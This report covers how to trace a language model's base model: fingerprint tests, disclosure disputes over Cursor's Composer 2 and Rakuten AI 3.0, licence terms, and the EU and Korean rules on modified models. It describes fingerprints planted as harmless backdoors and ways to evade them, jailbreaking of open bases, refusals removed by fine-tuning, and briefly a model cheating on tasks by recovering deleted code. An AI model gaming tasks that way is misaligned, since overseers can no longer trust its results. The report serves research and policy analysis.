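Capable models often agree because they know the right answer. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, therefore look for unusual mistakes that a model shares with its descendants. Their method works in four steps:

1. They give the original model 3,000 multiple-choice questions, each with the options in four different orders.
2. They keep the questions on which it consistently chooses the same wrong answer and an unrelated model usually doesn't.
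3. They select 40 of these, favouring mistakes that the original strongly prefers and the unrelated model rarely makes.
4. They put the 40 questions to the suspect model in all four orders and count how many of its 160 answers repeat the original's mistake.

In one illustration, the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B made the same choice as the base model on 39 of 40 such questions, while Qwen3-1.7B, a separate model, did so on 10. The investigator needs the original model's token probabilities but only text from the suspect model.

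The researchers tested Stemma on 56 public models from seven groups, with 98 related pairs and 672 unrelated ones. With the threshold set to flag at most 1% of unrelated pairs, it identified 87.8% of related pairs. Four older methods identified between 7% and 19%. Much of that gap came from prompt format, because base models received plain text and most of the others received chat messages. When every model received plain text, the test by Nikolic and colleagues identified 81.6% and Stemma 89.8%. Stemma's main advantage is that it works despite differences in presentation, which matters for testing a product with hidden instructions. It also worked well when the team changed the system prompt, asked the model to play a role or added retrieved documents.

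The adapted models included fine-tuned, merged, quantised and distilled versions, with no category for continued pretraining, and the published results don't separate them by type. One model labelled as fine-tuned, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, comes from the coding model that Alibaba trained on 5.5 trillion additional tokens, but its score isn't reported separately. Continued pretraining could be a particular problem for this method because the new corpus may correct the parent's mistakes, as a medical corpus is meant to do for medical ones. Choosing questions from fields outside the new corpus might help.

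The false positive rate is also uncertain because the seven groups include no models trained separately on identical data, as the Pythia models were. Three of the groups are Qwen models with similar designs and training, which does make the test harder. A company could defeat the method by training its model on the public question set, and the researchers did not test the method against deliberate evasion.

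*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) constructs questions instead of selecting them. For each of 300 pairs of words, a program searches for a prompt that makes the original model slightly prefer one word to the other. Descendants tend to keep these slight preferences. Using only the models' text output, the method identified 87% to 96% of post-trained versions, depending on the base model, and wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of unrelated models. It mostly missed versions whose general ability had fallen sharply. In the *Stemma* comparison, which used a third of the prompts and a much shorter search, it identified only 7% of related pairs. The original paper's evaluation covered popular post-trained and quantised models but did not separately test long continued pretraining.

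### Fingerprints planted before release

A developer can also prepare for later disputes by planting a fingerprint, usually a set of secret questions with unusual answers. The developer fine-tunes the model on these pairs before publishing it, and can later check whether a suspected descendant gives the same answers. The fingerprint is technically a harmless backdoor, and this test works only if the original model was released with one.

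The answers have to be unusual enough to identify the model, but forcing it to give absurd answers to ordinary questions damages its other abilities. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) uses answers that are plausible but unlikely. For example, the model might answer "Deutsch" instead of "German" when asked for Germany's official language. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues planted 24,576 question-answer pairs in Llama 3.1 8B this way, with little loss of performance. Having many pairs is useful because each test reveals the questions it uses, and a company could then block them.

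If the developer secretly chose each answer at random from k candidates, the chance of a false match is limited by

$$\text{false positive rate}\le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2}{M}\Big(m-\frac{M}{k}\Big)^{2}\right)$$

where M is the number of questions and m is the number of matching answers the developer requires. With three candidates per answer, an unrelated model should match about 33 of 100 questions. If the developer requires more than 60 matches, the false positive rate is below 1 in a million. A fingerprint can therefore lose many of its answers and still identify the model.

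How many answers survive depends on the design and the later training. Nasery and colleagues found that more of their pairs survived fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public set of instructions, than those of two older designs. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of its fingerprints survived fine-tuning on Alpaca or medical conversations. In *PREE* (2025), however, two older kinds of fingerprint almost disappeared after more extensive LoRA fine-tuning, while the paper's new design kept more than half of its planted answers.

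All of these results come from fine-tuning, so they don't show what would remain after 50 billion tokens of new text. Backdoors from pretraining have sometimes survived post-training, but post-training is also much shorter than a large continued pretraining run. To rely on a fingerprint, a developer would need to plant it, continue pretraining for a realistic length and count how many of the fingerprint answers remain.

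In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model to organise its conclusions in one field, such as mathematics or medicine, according to secret sentence structures. The wording can vary, so a filter can't remove the fingerprint just by blocking known phrases. To check a suspect model, they ask it 100 new questions from that field and claim a match only if more than 22 answers use one of the structures. They could still detect the fingerprint in all 57 combinations of model and condition they tested, including models that had been fine-tuned, pruned or quantised.

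The fingerprint also passed to models distilled from the fingerprinted one, even when only 5% of the distillation data came from the chosen field. This helps a developer who wants to detect any unauthorised use, but finding the fingerprint can't show whether the suspect model inherited the weights or only learned from the original model's answers.

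## Undisclosed base models: names, licences and public records

Investigators would rarely need these tests if developers always named the model they started from. Hosting sites and licences provide several places to name it, but developers fill in most of these records themselves, and nobody routinely checks them. In March 2026, Cursor and Rakuten each released a large model without naming a base. In both cases, outsiders soon pointed to a Chinese open-weight model as the base, using technical details the companies had left visible.

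### Where developers record a model's origin

The fullest record is usually the model card, the documentation page that accompanies a model on a hosting site. NVIDIA's hosted copy of the card for RakutenAI-7B, Rakuten's earlier Japanese model, identifies the exact checkpoint Rakuten started from, Mistral-7B-v0.1. But a card is free text, and a developer can write a long one without mentioning the base model.

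A Hugging Face model card begins with a block of machine-readable fields, including "base model". For RakutenAI-2.0-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, Rakuten entered the immediate parent, RakutenAI-7B. Readers have to open the parent's card to learn of the model's Mistral origin, and if that card were removed, they could no longer trace it this way.

The field can hold several parents but doesn't explain what each contributed. TylorShine, in *RAI-3.0-R1-VECTOR*, lists three for a merged model with this formula:

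$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{DeepSeek-R1-0528}}+\left(\theta_{\text{RakutenAI-3.0}}-\theta_{\text{DeepSeek-V3-0324}}\right)$$

All three have the same status in the field, although the formula subtracts one of them. Hugging Face distinguishes between fine-tuned, adapter, merged and quantised models, but it has no category for continued pretraining. A model trained on a trillion new tokens therefore counts as fine-tuned, like one trained on a thousand examples.

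The configuration file is harder to leave blank, because software needs it to load the model. It gives the architecture type, the number of layers and their width, but these details don't show where the weights came from. Some configuration files also include the name of the model or folder the developer loaded the weights from. That can reveal the parent model, but it is often just a location on a private disk, and anyone can edit it.

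Licence notices are the fourth record. The first developer's copyright notice should stay with the model, but a later developer can delete it or replace the whole licence file. A notice can also refer only to reused software, as in the Solar Open dispute.

### Family trees with missing parents

Researchers use the base-model field to draw family trees of published models. In a survey that Bin Adil and Aamir cite, more than 60% of models on Hugging Face documented no parent, which shows how incomplete these trees are. Some of those models have no parent because their developers trained them from random weights. A blank field doesn't distinguish them from models with an undisclosed parent, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how many developers are hiding one.

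*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* covers 1.86 million models. Models with the same parent tend to have metadata and model cards that resemble each other's more than the parent's. Cards also get shorter from parent to child and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Documentation therefore tends to be worse for models several steps away from the original, where readers need it most.

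Undeclared parents also bias the family trees. A model with an empty parent field is treated as the root of a new family, so all its descendants are attached to the wrong root. Products such as Composer 2 don't appear at all, because the company never published the weights. The 16% of downloads that Longpre and colleagues attributed to continued pretraining could therefore understate how much people use such models.

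### How a developer found Kimi in Composer 2

Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. The launch post, *Introducing Composer 2* (2026), attributed the model's improvement to Cursor's "first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining requires an existing model, so the post implied that Composer 2 had a base model, but it didn't name it.

VentureBeat reports that a developer, Fynn, identified Composer 2's base model within hours. Fynn sent the application's traffic through a proxy, a program for reading messages on their way to the server. One outgoing request contained the model identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The first part matches Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" presumably stands for reinforcement learning. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for Composer 1.5 and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well, so the discovery depended on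 an oversight.

Cursor confirmed the connection, which the identifier alone would have left in some doubt because it is only a label. Fynn described Composer 2 as just Kimi with reinforcement learning, which left out the continued pretraining. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total compute. Co-founder Aman Sanger called Cursor's failure to disclose the base model "a miss".

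In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that Kimi provided the foundation. It added that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership. Having permission to use the model was separate from telling Cursor's customers which model they were using.

Robinson's figure means that Cursor used about three times as much compute on Composer 2 as had gone into the base. That is a fair answer to the suggestion that Cursor had merely renamed Kimi, but it doesn't measure how much of the model changed. Reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to generate attempts at tasks, and only part of it to change the weights. Qwen2.5-Coder was still easy to match to its parent after training on 5.5 trillion additional tokens. If Cursor published Composer 2's weights, tests of descent would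 very probably link them to Kimi too.

### What Cursor disclosed afterwards

When Composer 1 came out in October 2025, a Cursor researcher avoided saying whether it was built on an open base model (Willison, 2025, *Composer*). The company became more forthcoming after the dispute over Composer 2.

| Model | What Cursor disclosed about the base |
|---|---|
| Composer 1 | No base named at launch |
| Composer 2 | No base named at launch, Kimi K2.5 confirmed afterwards |
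| Composer 2.5 | Kimi K2.5 named at launch |
| Grok 4.5 | No base named at launch |

In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush introduced the full report on Cursor's site and named Kimi K2.5 as the open base. Cursor disclosed the base of its next model from the start. *Introducing Composer 2.5* states that the model uses the same Kimi checkpoint as Composer 2. News coverage could then name the base from the beginning, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* did.

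According to Cursor's product page, *Composer*, Cursor's own training accounts for 85% of Composer 2.5's compute. If Cursor counted compute the same way for both models, its own training grew from about three times the base model's compute to almost six times. A chart on the page shows Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5 and Cursor's training separately, because Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by continuing the pretraining of Kimi K2. Composer 2.5 therefore builds on Kimi K2 through at least two rounds of further training, first by Moonshot and then by Cursor.

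Naming the base model gives only part of a model's provenance. In the launch post for Composer 2.5, Cursor describes its reinforcement learning in some detail, including cases in which the model cheated on tasks by recovering deleted code, but not the corpus it used for continued pretraining. An evaluator would know which base model to test but not which subjects the continued pretraining covered.

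Cursor also announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model* reports that one of Cursor's founders promised a model with no open-source base, and that SpaceX had recently acquired Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, which it trained with Cursor, in July.

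Grok 4.5 may be the promised model, but Cursor's announcement, *Presentamos Grok 4.5*, doesn't make this clear. Cursor mentions joint training and trillions of tokens of its own data, but doesn't name a base model or repeat the words "from scratch". The two companies could have started from random weights or from an earlier Grok model.

Product names have since become a worse guide to origin. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Cursor took the name Grok Build on 30 November. The product page now carries the new name but still credits Kimi K2.5 as the base of Composer 2.5, so a customer who selects Composer 2.5 in a product named after Musk's model is using a model built from Moonshot's weights.

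### Rakuten AI 3.0 and the DeepSeek configuration file

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, released Rakuten AI 3.0 on 17 March 2026, two days before Composer 2 came out. Rakuten (2026) described Rakuten AI 3.0 as Japan's largest high-performance AI model. A government programme, GENIAC, paid part of the training cost. The company said it had developed the model by "leveraging the best from the open source community" and adding its own bilingual data, engineering and research. It didn't name the open model or models it had used.

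Rakuten (2026) does not name the base model in the model card either. It lists 671 billion total weights, 37 billion of them active for each token, and an Apache 2.0 licence. Both numbers match DeepSeek V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024.

King of Computer Media's *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026) reports that, within a day, users found the model type "deepseek_v3" in the configuration file. The model's width of 7,168 and its 61 layers also matched DeepSeek's model. The first upload lacked DeepSeek's MIT licence notice, but after criticism Rakuten added a NOTICE file acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright. The article is openly hostile to Rakuten, so its account of the company's motives deserves caution.

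Calling Rakuten's model just a renamed DeepSeek V3 overstates the technical evidence. A configuration file can't distinguish DeepSeek's weights from new weights in the same design, and a copyright notice might refer only to code. Rakuten says it fine-tuned the model and used its own data, but it doesn't give the amount of training in either the announcement or the model card.

Rakuten had made no public statement by the time of that article. A later post on the company's blog, *Dawn of the Super Agent*, includes Rakuten AI 3.0 among its models "based on open models". That admission, the identical dimensions and the added notice make DeepSeek V3 by far the most likely parent. TylorShine's merge relies on the same conclusion and specifies the March 2025 update, V3-0324. The subtraction only makes sense if Rakuten started from those weights or very similar ones, so the merge assumes the parent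 without testing for it. Since both companies published their weights, comparing the embeddings and attention matrices could settle the question.

The omission stood out because Rakuten had plainly named Mistral two years earlier. King of Computer Media quotes a Japanese researcher, known online as umiyuki, who asked why the company had become vague. Japanese critics also objected to spending public money on a model with an undisclosed Chinese base, much as Ko had objected to Solar Open. Their complaint has more support than his did, though adapting a foreign model could still be a sensible use of a subsidy. Taxpayers would need to know the base model to judge what the subsidy had added.

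### What the licences require

Whether a company has to name its base model depends on the licence and on how it offers its own model. The ordinary MIT licence requires anyone who distributes copies to keep the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache 2.0 adds a few duties, such as marking changed files. Neither requires the new model's name to mention the old one. A company that runs the model on its own servers doesn't distribute copies to its users, so it normally has no duty to tell them anything.

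Meta's Llama 3.1 licence goes much further. Anyone who distributes a derivative, or offers a product that contains one, must display "Built with Llama". If they release a model that they made or improved with Llama's weights or outputs, its name must begin with "Llama". The naming rule therefore also covers models distilled from Llama. Even prominent developers don't always follow it exactly. DeepSeek named its distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which puts "Llama" near the end.

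Moonshot added one condition to the MIT licence for Kimi K2.5. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the Kimi K2.5 name. Unlike the plain MIT licence, this condition applies even to a company that keeps the weights on its own servers. A user quoted the condition in the Cursor forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!* and asked why Cursor hadn't complied.

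DeepSeek and Alibaba have each used more than one licence. DeepSeek published the original V3 weights under its own model licence, which restricts certain harmful and military uses, and switched to MIT for V3-0324. Alibaba released the open Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0, but the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 is under a separate Qwen licence.

| Model and licence | Naming the base | Notices in distributed copies | Size threshold |
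|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Meta's licence | "Llama" at the start of the model's name, and "Built with Llama" displayed | Copy of the licence and Meta's notice | More than 700 million monthly users: permission from Meta needed |
| Kimi K2.5, modified MIT | "Kimi K2.5" displayed, above the threshold only | Copyright notice and licence text | 100 million monthly users or $20 million monthly revenue |
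| DeepSeek V3, original licence | None | Copy of the licence, existing notices, marked changes and use restrictions | None |
| DeepSeek V3-0324, MIT | None | Copyright notice and licence text | None |
| Qwen3, Apache 2.0 | None | Copy of the licence, existing notices and marked changes | None |
| Qwen2.5 72B, Qwen licence | "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in the documentation | Copy of the licence, Alibaba's notice and marked changes | More than 100 million monthly users: permission from Alibaba needed |

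Meta counts a company's users in the month before the Llama version came out, so a start-up that grows past 700 million users later does not trigger the condition. Moonshot's condition has no such fixed date, and its revenue limit is low for a successful business product. Cursor announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue exceeded $1 billion, or about $83 million a month, which is more than four times the limit.

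Under the public licence, Cursor would therefore have had to display Kimi's name. But a company can negotiate different terms with the copyright owner, and Moonshot's reference to an authorised commercial partnership suggests that Cursor or Fireworks did so. Neither Cursor nor Moonshot has published the agreement, so VentureBeat's suggestion that Cursor may not have met the licence's attribution requirement is plausible but unproven.

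If Rakuten started from V3-0324, its mistake was omitting the MIT licence notice, and adding the notice later largely fixed that. The MIT licence allowed Rakuten to release its own additions under Apache 2.0. If Rakuten started from the original V3, it also had to pass on DeepSeek's use restrictions, which Apache 2.0 doesn't contain.

### Whether the duties reach later generations

Suppose a small company continues pretraining Kimi K2.5 and publishes the result, and a large company builds a product on it. The large company would have to display Kimi's name, even though it downloaded nothing from Moonshot, because Moonshot's condition explicitly covers derivative works. Llama's terms also cover derivatives, and they require each distributor to pass on a copy of the agreement. DeepSeek's original licence requires later developers to impose its use restrictions on their own users.

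The plain MIT and Apache licences require less, but their notices are also meant to be kept in later models derived from the original. The MIT notice has to accompany any "substantial portions" of the original, a phrase written for software, where people can compare lines of code. Long continued pretraining changes almost every weight, yet the model still depends on the values it started from. The new model's developer could argue that nothing of the original remains, and the original developer could respond with a test showing that the new model descends from theirs. Courts would have to decide which view fits the licence.

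They may also have to decide whether copyright protects model weights at all, since a training program calculates them without a person choosing the values. If it doesn't, a licence may still bind, as a contract, the people who agreed to it. The large company in the example might never have agreed to Moonshot's terms, especially if the small one had replaced them with Apache 2.0.

If copyright does apply, replacing the licence file doesn't cancel the original conditions, because the small company can't grant rights it never had. The large company could then breach those conditions without knowing it. The replacement licences that *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found across Hugging Face, and the 314 StarCoder applications that dropped its licence category, suggest that many developers are in this position. To avoid this, a company has to trace the model back to its first release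 and read every licence along the way.

### Reasons to name the base, and reasons companies don't

Disclosing the base model helps safety because a model can inherit its base's faults. A hospital that knows which base its medical assistant was built on can check for that base's known faults. Without the name, it has to treat every product as new. VentureBeat adds that business customers need the information to check whether a product meets their own supplier and compliance rules.

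Disclosure also lets readers judge a developer's claims. In its launch post, Cursor compared Composer 2 with its own previous model but not with the base. Adding the scores that Cursor later published for Kimi changes the picture:

| Test | Composer 1.5 | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, developer's own score | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 44.2 | 36.0 | – | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.9 | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 |
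| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.9 | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |

On Cursor's own test, Kimi started below Composer 1.5, so Cursor's training appears responsible for the whole improvement. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the new base's share of the improvement depends on which of Kimi's two scores is right. Someone who read only the launch post would not have known to ask how much the base contributed.

Credit is another reason to disclose a base model. Moonshot used a large amount of compute to train a model it then gave away, and public recognition is one of the few benefits it can expect from developers who don't pay. If companies regularly hide their base models, the original developers have less reason to publish weights or choose permissive licences.

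Companies can have commercial reasons not to disclose a base model. VentureBeat infers that Cursor, then valued at $29.3 billion, wanted investors and customers to see it as a research company, and that a Chinese base was politically awkward. Some customers have rules against Chinese technology, and may not distinguish between sending data to a company in China and running downloaded weights on an American server. Avoiding a Chinese base would have been difficult, because all three candidate base models in Cursor's technical report came from Chinese developers.

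A company may also want to keep a useful choice of base from its competitors, or to change bases without explaining each change to its customers. Hiding the base also gives modest protection against attacks. Attackers who know which open-weight model a product is built on can search it in private for prompts that defeat its refusals, and some of those prompts may also work on the product. If the base is hidden, determined attackers can still try prompts from all the likely bases, and people trying to fix the weakness don't know which base was used either.

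Companies may lose less business by naming their base models than they fear. When Cursor launched Composer 2.5, it named Kimi as the base, kept Composer 2's standard price and doubled the price of the fast version. But this is one company with a popular product, and others might lose more business by naming a Chinese base. Such a company could disclose the base privately to customers and evaluators so that they could run the right tests. Independent researchers, who uncovered the connection to Kimi and the signs of DeepSeek, would still have to identify the base themselves.

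## When a further-trained model counts as a new model

People can disagree about whether a further-trained model is a new model or a version of the old one, even when its developer names the base model. In the European Union, this distinction can determine who must document the model and assess its risks. In South Korea, it determined whether a company could stay in a government-funded competition.

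### Criteria that disagree

Under the strictest criterion, a model is new only if its training began from random weights, so every product of continued pretraining is a version of its base. Tests of descent can check this, but the criterion leaves out everything the later developer did. It also needs a rule for mixed cases such as Solar Open 2, which took 2.3% of its starting weights from an older model.

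Share of compute and share of data both measure how much of the training the later developer did, the first in computation and the second in tokens. If a dense model keeps its size, the two shares are almost equal, because each token takes about the same amount of computation. They diverge in reinforcement learning, which can use a lot of compute without adding much outside text.

Change in behaviour is closest to what users and safety evaluators care about. But the measured change depends on the tests used, and a model can change a lot on one test and hardly at all on another.

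A model can count as new by one of these criteria and not by another. Composer 2 is a version of Kimi K2.5 by weights, because it started from them, but most of the compute was Cursor's. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lost most of its refusals after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples. It was still Meta's model by weights, compute and data, but Meta's safety tests were no longer a reliable guide to its behaviour.

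### The European Commission's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July 2025, explain when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider too. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models. As an indicative criterion, the Commission uses compute:

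$$\frac{C_{\text{modification}}}{C_{\text{original}}}>\frac{1}{3}$$

C is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that make up training. The modifier therefore crosses the threshold when it contributes more than a quarter of the combined compute. The threshold is relative because training on the same data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed number would treat small and large models differently.

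A modifier who doesn't know the original figure can often estimate it. For large dense models, the annex to the guidelines gives the approximation

$$C\approx 6PD$$

where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens, and it accepts an error of up to 30%. The open-weight releases in Islam and Zaman's sample usually stated the size of their training data, so most modifiers should be able to make this estimate.

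If they can't, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) when the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) when it doesn't.

This fallback is usually stricter than the ordinary rule. One model in the annex has 1.7 billion weights and 36 trillion training tokens, which implies about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute. A modifier who knows this figure can use about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP without becoming a provider. The fallback, which applies when the modifier doesn't know the figure, sets the limit at just over a quarter of that amount.

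### What a new provider has to do

A modifier that becomes a provider must document the modification for regulators and for companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy for the data it added, and publish a summary of those data. The first provider remains responsible for the original training. A company based outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to supply the documentation or appoint the representative, unless the model has systemic risk. The European Commission doesn't count a licence as open source if it requires additional permission above a certain number of users. Llama 3.1's licence has such a condition and covers derivatives, so developers who build on Llama 3.1 probably can't use the exemption.

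The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk, because the Commission then presumes that the modified one does too. The new provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

This applies only when someone other than the original provider does the further training. If the original provider does it, the European Commission treats the result as the same model, even under a new name. The Commission explains in its online answers that it has chosen this approach "for now" because it can't yet distinguish well between minor and major updates. Moonshot's own further training of Kimi K2 into Kimi K2.5 would therefore normally count as development of the same model, while the same training by an outsider could make the outsider a new provider.

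Those answers still included the one-third rule and the fallback in April 2026. According to the guidelines, the Commission can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, from 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

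### Applying the rule to Composer 2 and Llemma

Cursor said that the base model accounted for about a quarter of Composer 2's total compute. Further training therefore used about three times as much compute as the base model, or about nine times the one-third threshold.

The official ratio could be lower. For models without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to changes in the weights, and it is unclear how much of the compute for generating attempts in reinforcement learning qualifies. But even if only an eighth of Cursor's compute counted, the ratio would be 0.375, still above a third.

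Composer 2 could also have systemic risk, which the Act presumes when a model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the annex, this total includes the compute used to produce any existing weights the model starts from. Composer 2's total is four times Kimi K2.5's, so it would exceed the threshold if Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

The chain from Llama 2 through Code Llama to Llemma comes much closer to the threshold. Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens. Zeng and colleagues put the two later rounds of training at 700 billion tokens in total, and Zhu and colleagues at about 750 billion. The table uses the lower total, split into 500 billion for Code Llama and 200 billion for Llemma, and assumes each model has exactly 7 billion weights.

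| Training round | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | Relative to all earlier training | Relative to Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | – | – |
| Code Llama 7B | 500 billion | 2.1 × 10²² | 25% | 25% |
| Llemma 7B | 200 billion | 0.8 × 10²² | 8% | 10% |
| Both later rounds | 700 billion | 2.9 × 10²² | – | 35% |

Each round is below a third, but together they exceed it, and Zhu and colleagues' figure would raise the sum to 37.5%. If Llemma's developers had started from Llama 2 and trained on all 700 billion tokens themselves, they would have crossed the threshold. Because they started from Code Llama, they added only 8%. Meta doesn't become a new provider at the first step either, since it made both Llama 2 and Code Llama.

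The example is only an illustration, because all three models predate the rule. The Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose above 10²³ FLOP. By this compute estimate, Llama 2 7B falls just short of that level, but the whole chain reaches 1.13 × 10²³ FLOP. This exposes another gap, because the rule for modifiers assumes that the original was already a general-purpose model and doesn't specify who is responsible when a model passes that level only through modification.

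If five companies train a model in turn, and each adds 30% to the compute used so far, the total grows to about 3.7 times the original (1.3⁵). Their modifications amount to about 2.7 times the original compute, or about eight times the threshold, yet none of the five becomes a provider.

The Commission's consultation draft had a partial remedy for models near the systemic-risk level. According to Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning*, a modifier would also have become a provider if its work raised the combined compute above 10²⁵ FLOP for the first time. A company that added 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have qualified. The published rule for modifiers has no such provision, and the company's added compute, at 22% of the original, is too little to meet the one-third test.

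Counting every modification since the last responsible provider would close the gap, but it could be unfair to whoever modified the model most recently. A company that added 2% might have to document years of training by others who kept poor records.

### What compute misses

The threshold's most serious weakness is that a modification that uses little compute can make a model much more dangerous. Fine-tuning Llama on those ten harmful examples took a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the original model. Hacker and Holweg describe an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If the organisation isn't a provider, nobody has to assess the altered model under the Act's systemic-risk rules, because the first provider didn't make the change and may not know about it.

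In principle, the Commission could still treat a company below the one-third threshold as a provider, because its guidelines call the threshold indicative and base the test on whether the change to the model is significant. But the guidelines don't describe any small modification that would qualify, and the Commission's *General FAQ* presents the one-third figure as the specific condition for becoming a provider. A company could reasonably conclude that it has no duties below that level.

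Measuring compute can also miss large changes to the network. Jiang and colleagues' smaller Marco-MoE model has 8 billion weights, about 13 times as many as the Qwen3-0.6B base it grew from. Because it uses only 0.6 billion weights per token, training it on 5 trillion tokens took about 1.8 × 10²² FLOP. The Commission's annex lists an unnamed model, apparently the same Qwen base, at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. This further training therefore used about 14% of the compute used to train the base, although it produced a model with a new architecture and many new weights.

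Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold and add what they call consequence scanning, a structured look at what could go wrong. If the scan showed that a modification created major risks, the modifier would become a provider however little compute it had used. This would cover the hate-speech case, as well as changes that involve no training, such as connecting a model to a collection of sensitive nuclear documents.

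The proposal is less convincing for accidental damage. A company fine-tuning a chat model on school mathematics would have no obvious reason to expect a safety problem, yet such training can weaken refusals. The company would have to test the finished model to find this out. It would also be judging its own risks, with a strong incentive to find them minor.

There is still a good case for a simple compute threshold. A developer can calculate the compute before training starts and know what the law will require, without arguing over which benchmark shows a significant change. A threshold based on behaviour could make a model's legal status depend on chance. Paramkusham's three copies of Gemma differed only in their random seed but had very different refusal rates.

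The high threshold also exempts small developers. The Estonian team's continued pretraining of an 8-billion-weight model on 47.9 billion tokens took about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, only 7% of the stricter fallback threshold. The European Commission intends most adaptations to stay outside the rules so that developers can build on existing models cheaply.

Compute is therefore a reasonable way to decide who should write the documentation, since a long training run usually means a lot of new data to describe, but it is a poor way to decide who should check a model's safety. Regulators could separate the two duties and ask anyone who releases altered weights to repeat a short set of safety tests, however much compute they used. Modifiers below the threshold have another reason to be careful, because Hacker and Holweg argue that they may still be liable for harm under product liability and tort law.

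### South Korea's independence rule

South Korea's science ministry applied a criterion based on weights in its Independent AI Foundation Model project, which gives competing teams computing resources to build national models. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said in a briefing on 15 January 2026 that a team must initialise its model's weights and then train them itself (translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project as Naver Cloud Fails*, 2026). Teams could use open-source work, but not rely on someone else's training.

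Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, failed this test. Its model, HyperCLOVA X Seed 32B Think, used a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen. An encoder turns images or sound into numbers that a language model can process. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of 99.51% between Naver's encoder and Qwen's. Unlike the accusers in the Solar Open dispute, the ministry didn't have to rely on such a score, because Naver had disclosed in its technical report that it used existing weights for its video and audio encoders.

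Naver replied that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed part was a small share of the model. According to Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026), the explanation came too late for the evaluators to consider. It probably wouldn't have helped, since the rule as Ryu described it made no exception for small components.

Ryu's reported comments leave it less clear what would have been enough. He told reporters that the problem was Naver's use of the encoder frozen, without updating its weights, which suggests that further training might have made it acceptable. But Asia Business Daily also quotes him as requiring teams to clear the weights completely and retrain, which would rule out continued pretraining of any foreign model. Digital Today's *Government to add one elite team in homegrown foundation model project* reports that Naver had fine-tuned the encoder,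 which conflicts with Ryu's description of it as frozen. Under the stricter reading, Composer 2 would fail the Korean test, although Cursor exceeds the European threshold by a factor of nine.

Asia Business Daily reports that the ministry also said any open-source components must leave a model free from external control and interference. This concern is separate from who trained the model. A company can keep running downloaded weights without Alibaba's help, but it may depend on Alibaba for the next version.

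The ministry found that the other teams had designed and trained their own models. Upstage and SK Telecom had faced complaints about how they credited earlier work, but the ministry treated these as ethical shortcomings that didn't affect eligibility. Ryu promised more detailed standards for the next round, including different scores for different degrees of direct training.

The scores released after the second evaluation in August had no separate category for independent training. *Ministry of Science and ICT Addresses 'Fairness' of Dokpamo Evaluation* (Kim, 2026) reports that benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert judgement for 35 and users' ratings for 25, so any credit for independent training was presumably part of the expert score. SK Telecom, Upstage and LG advanced with 69.0 to 70.6 points. Motif Technologies scored 65.8 and did not advance, although it had built its own architecture,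 tokenizer and optimiser and had the best result on the main international benchmark (Money Today, *National Representative AI Second Selection*, 2026).

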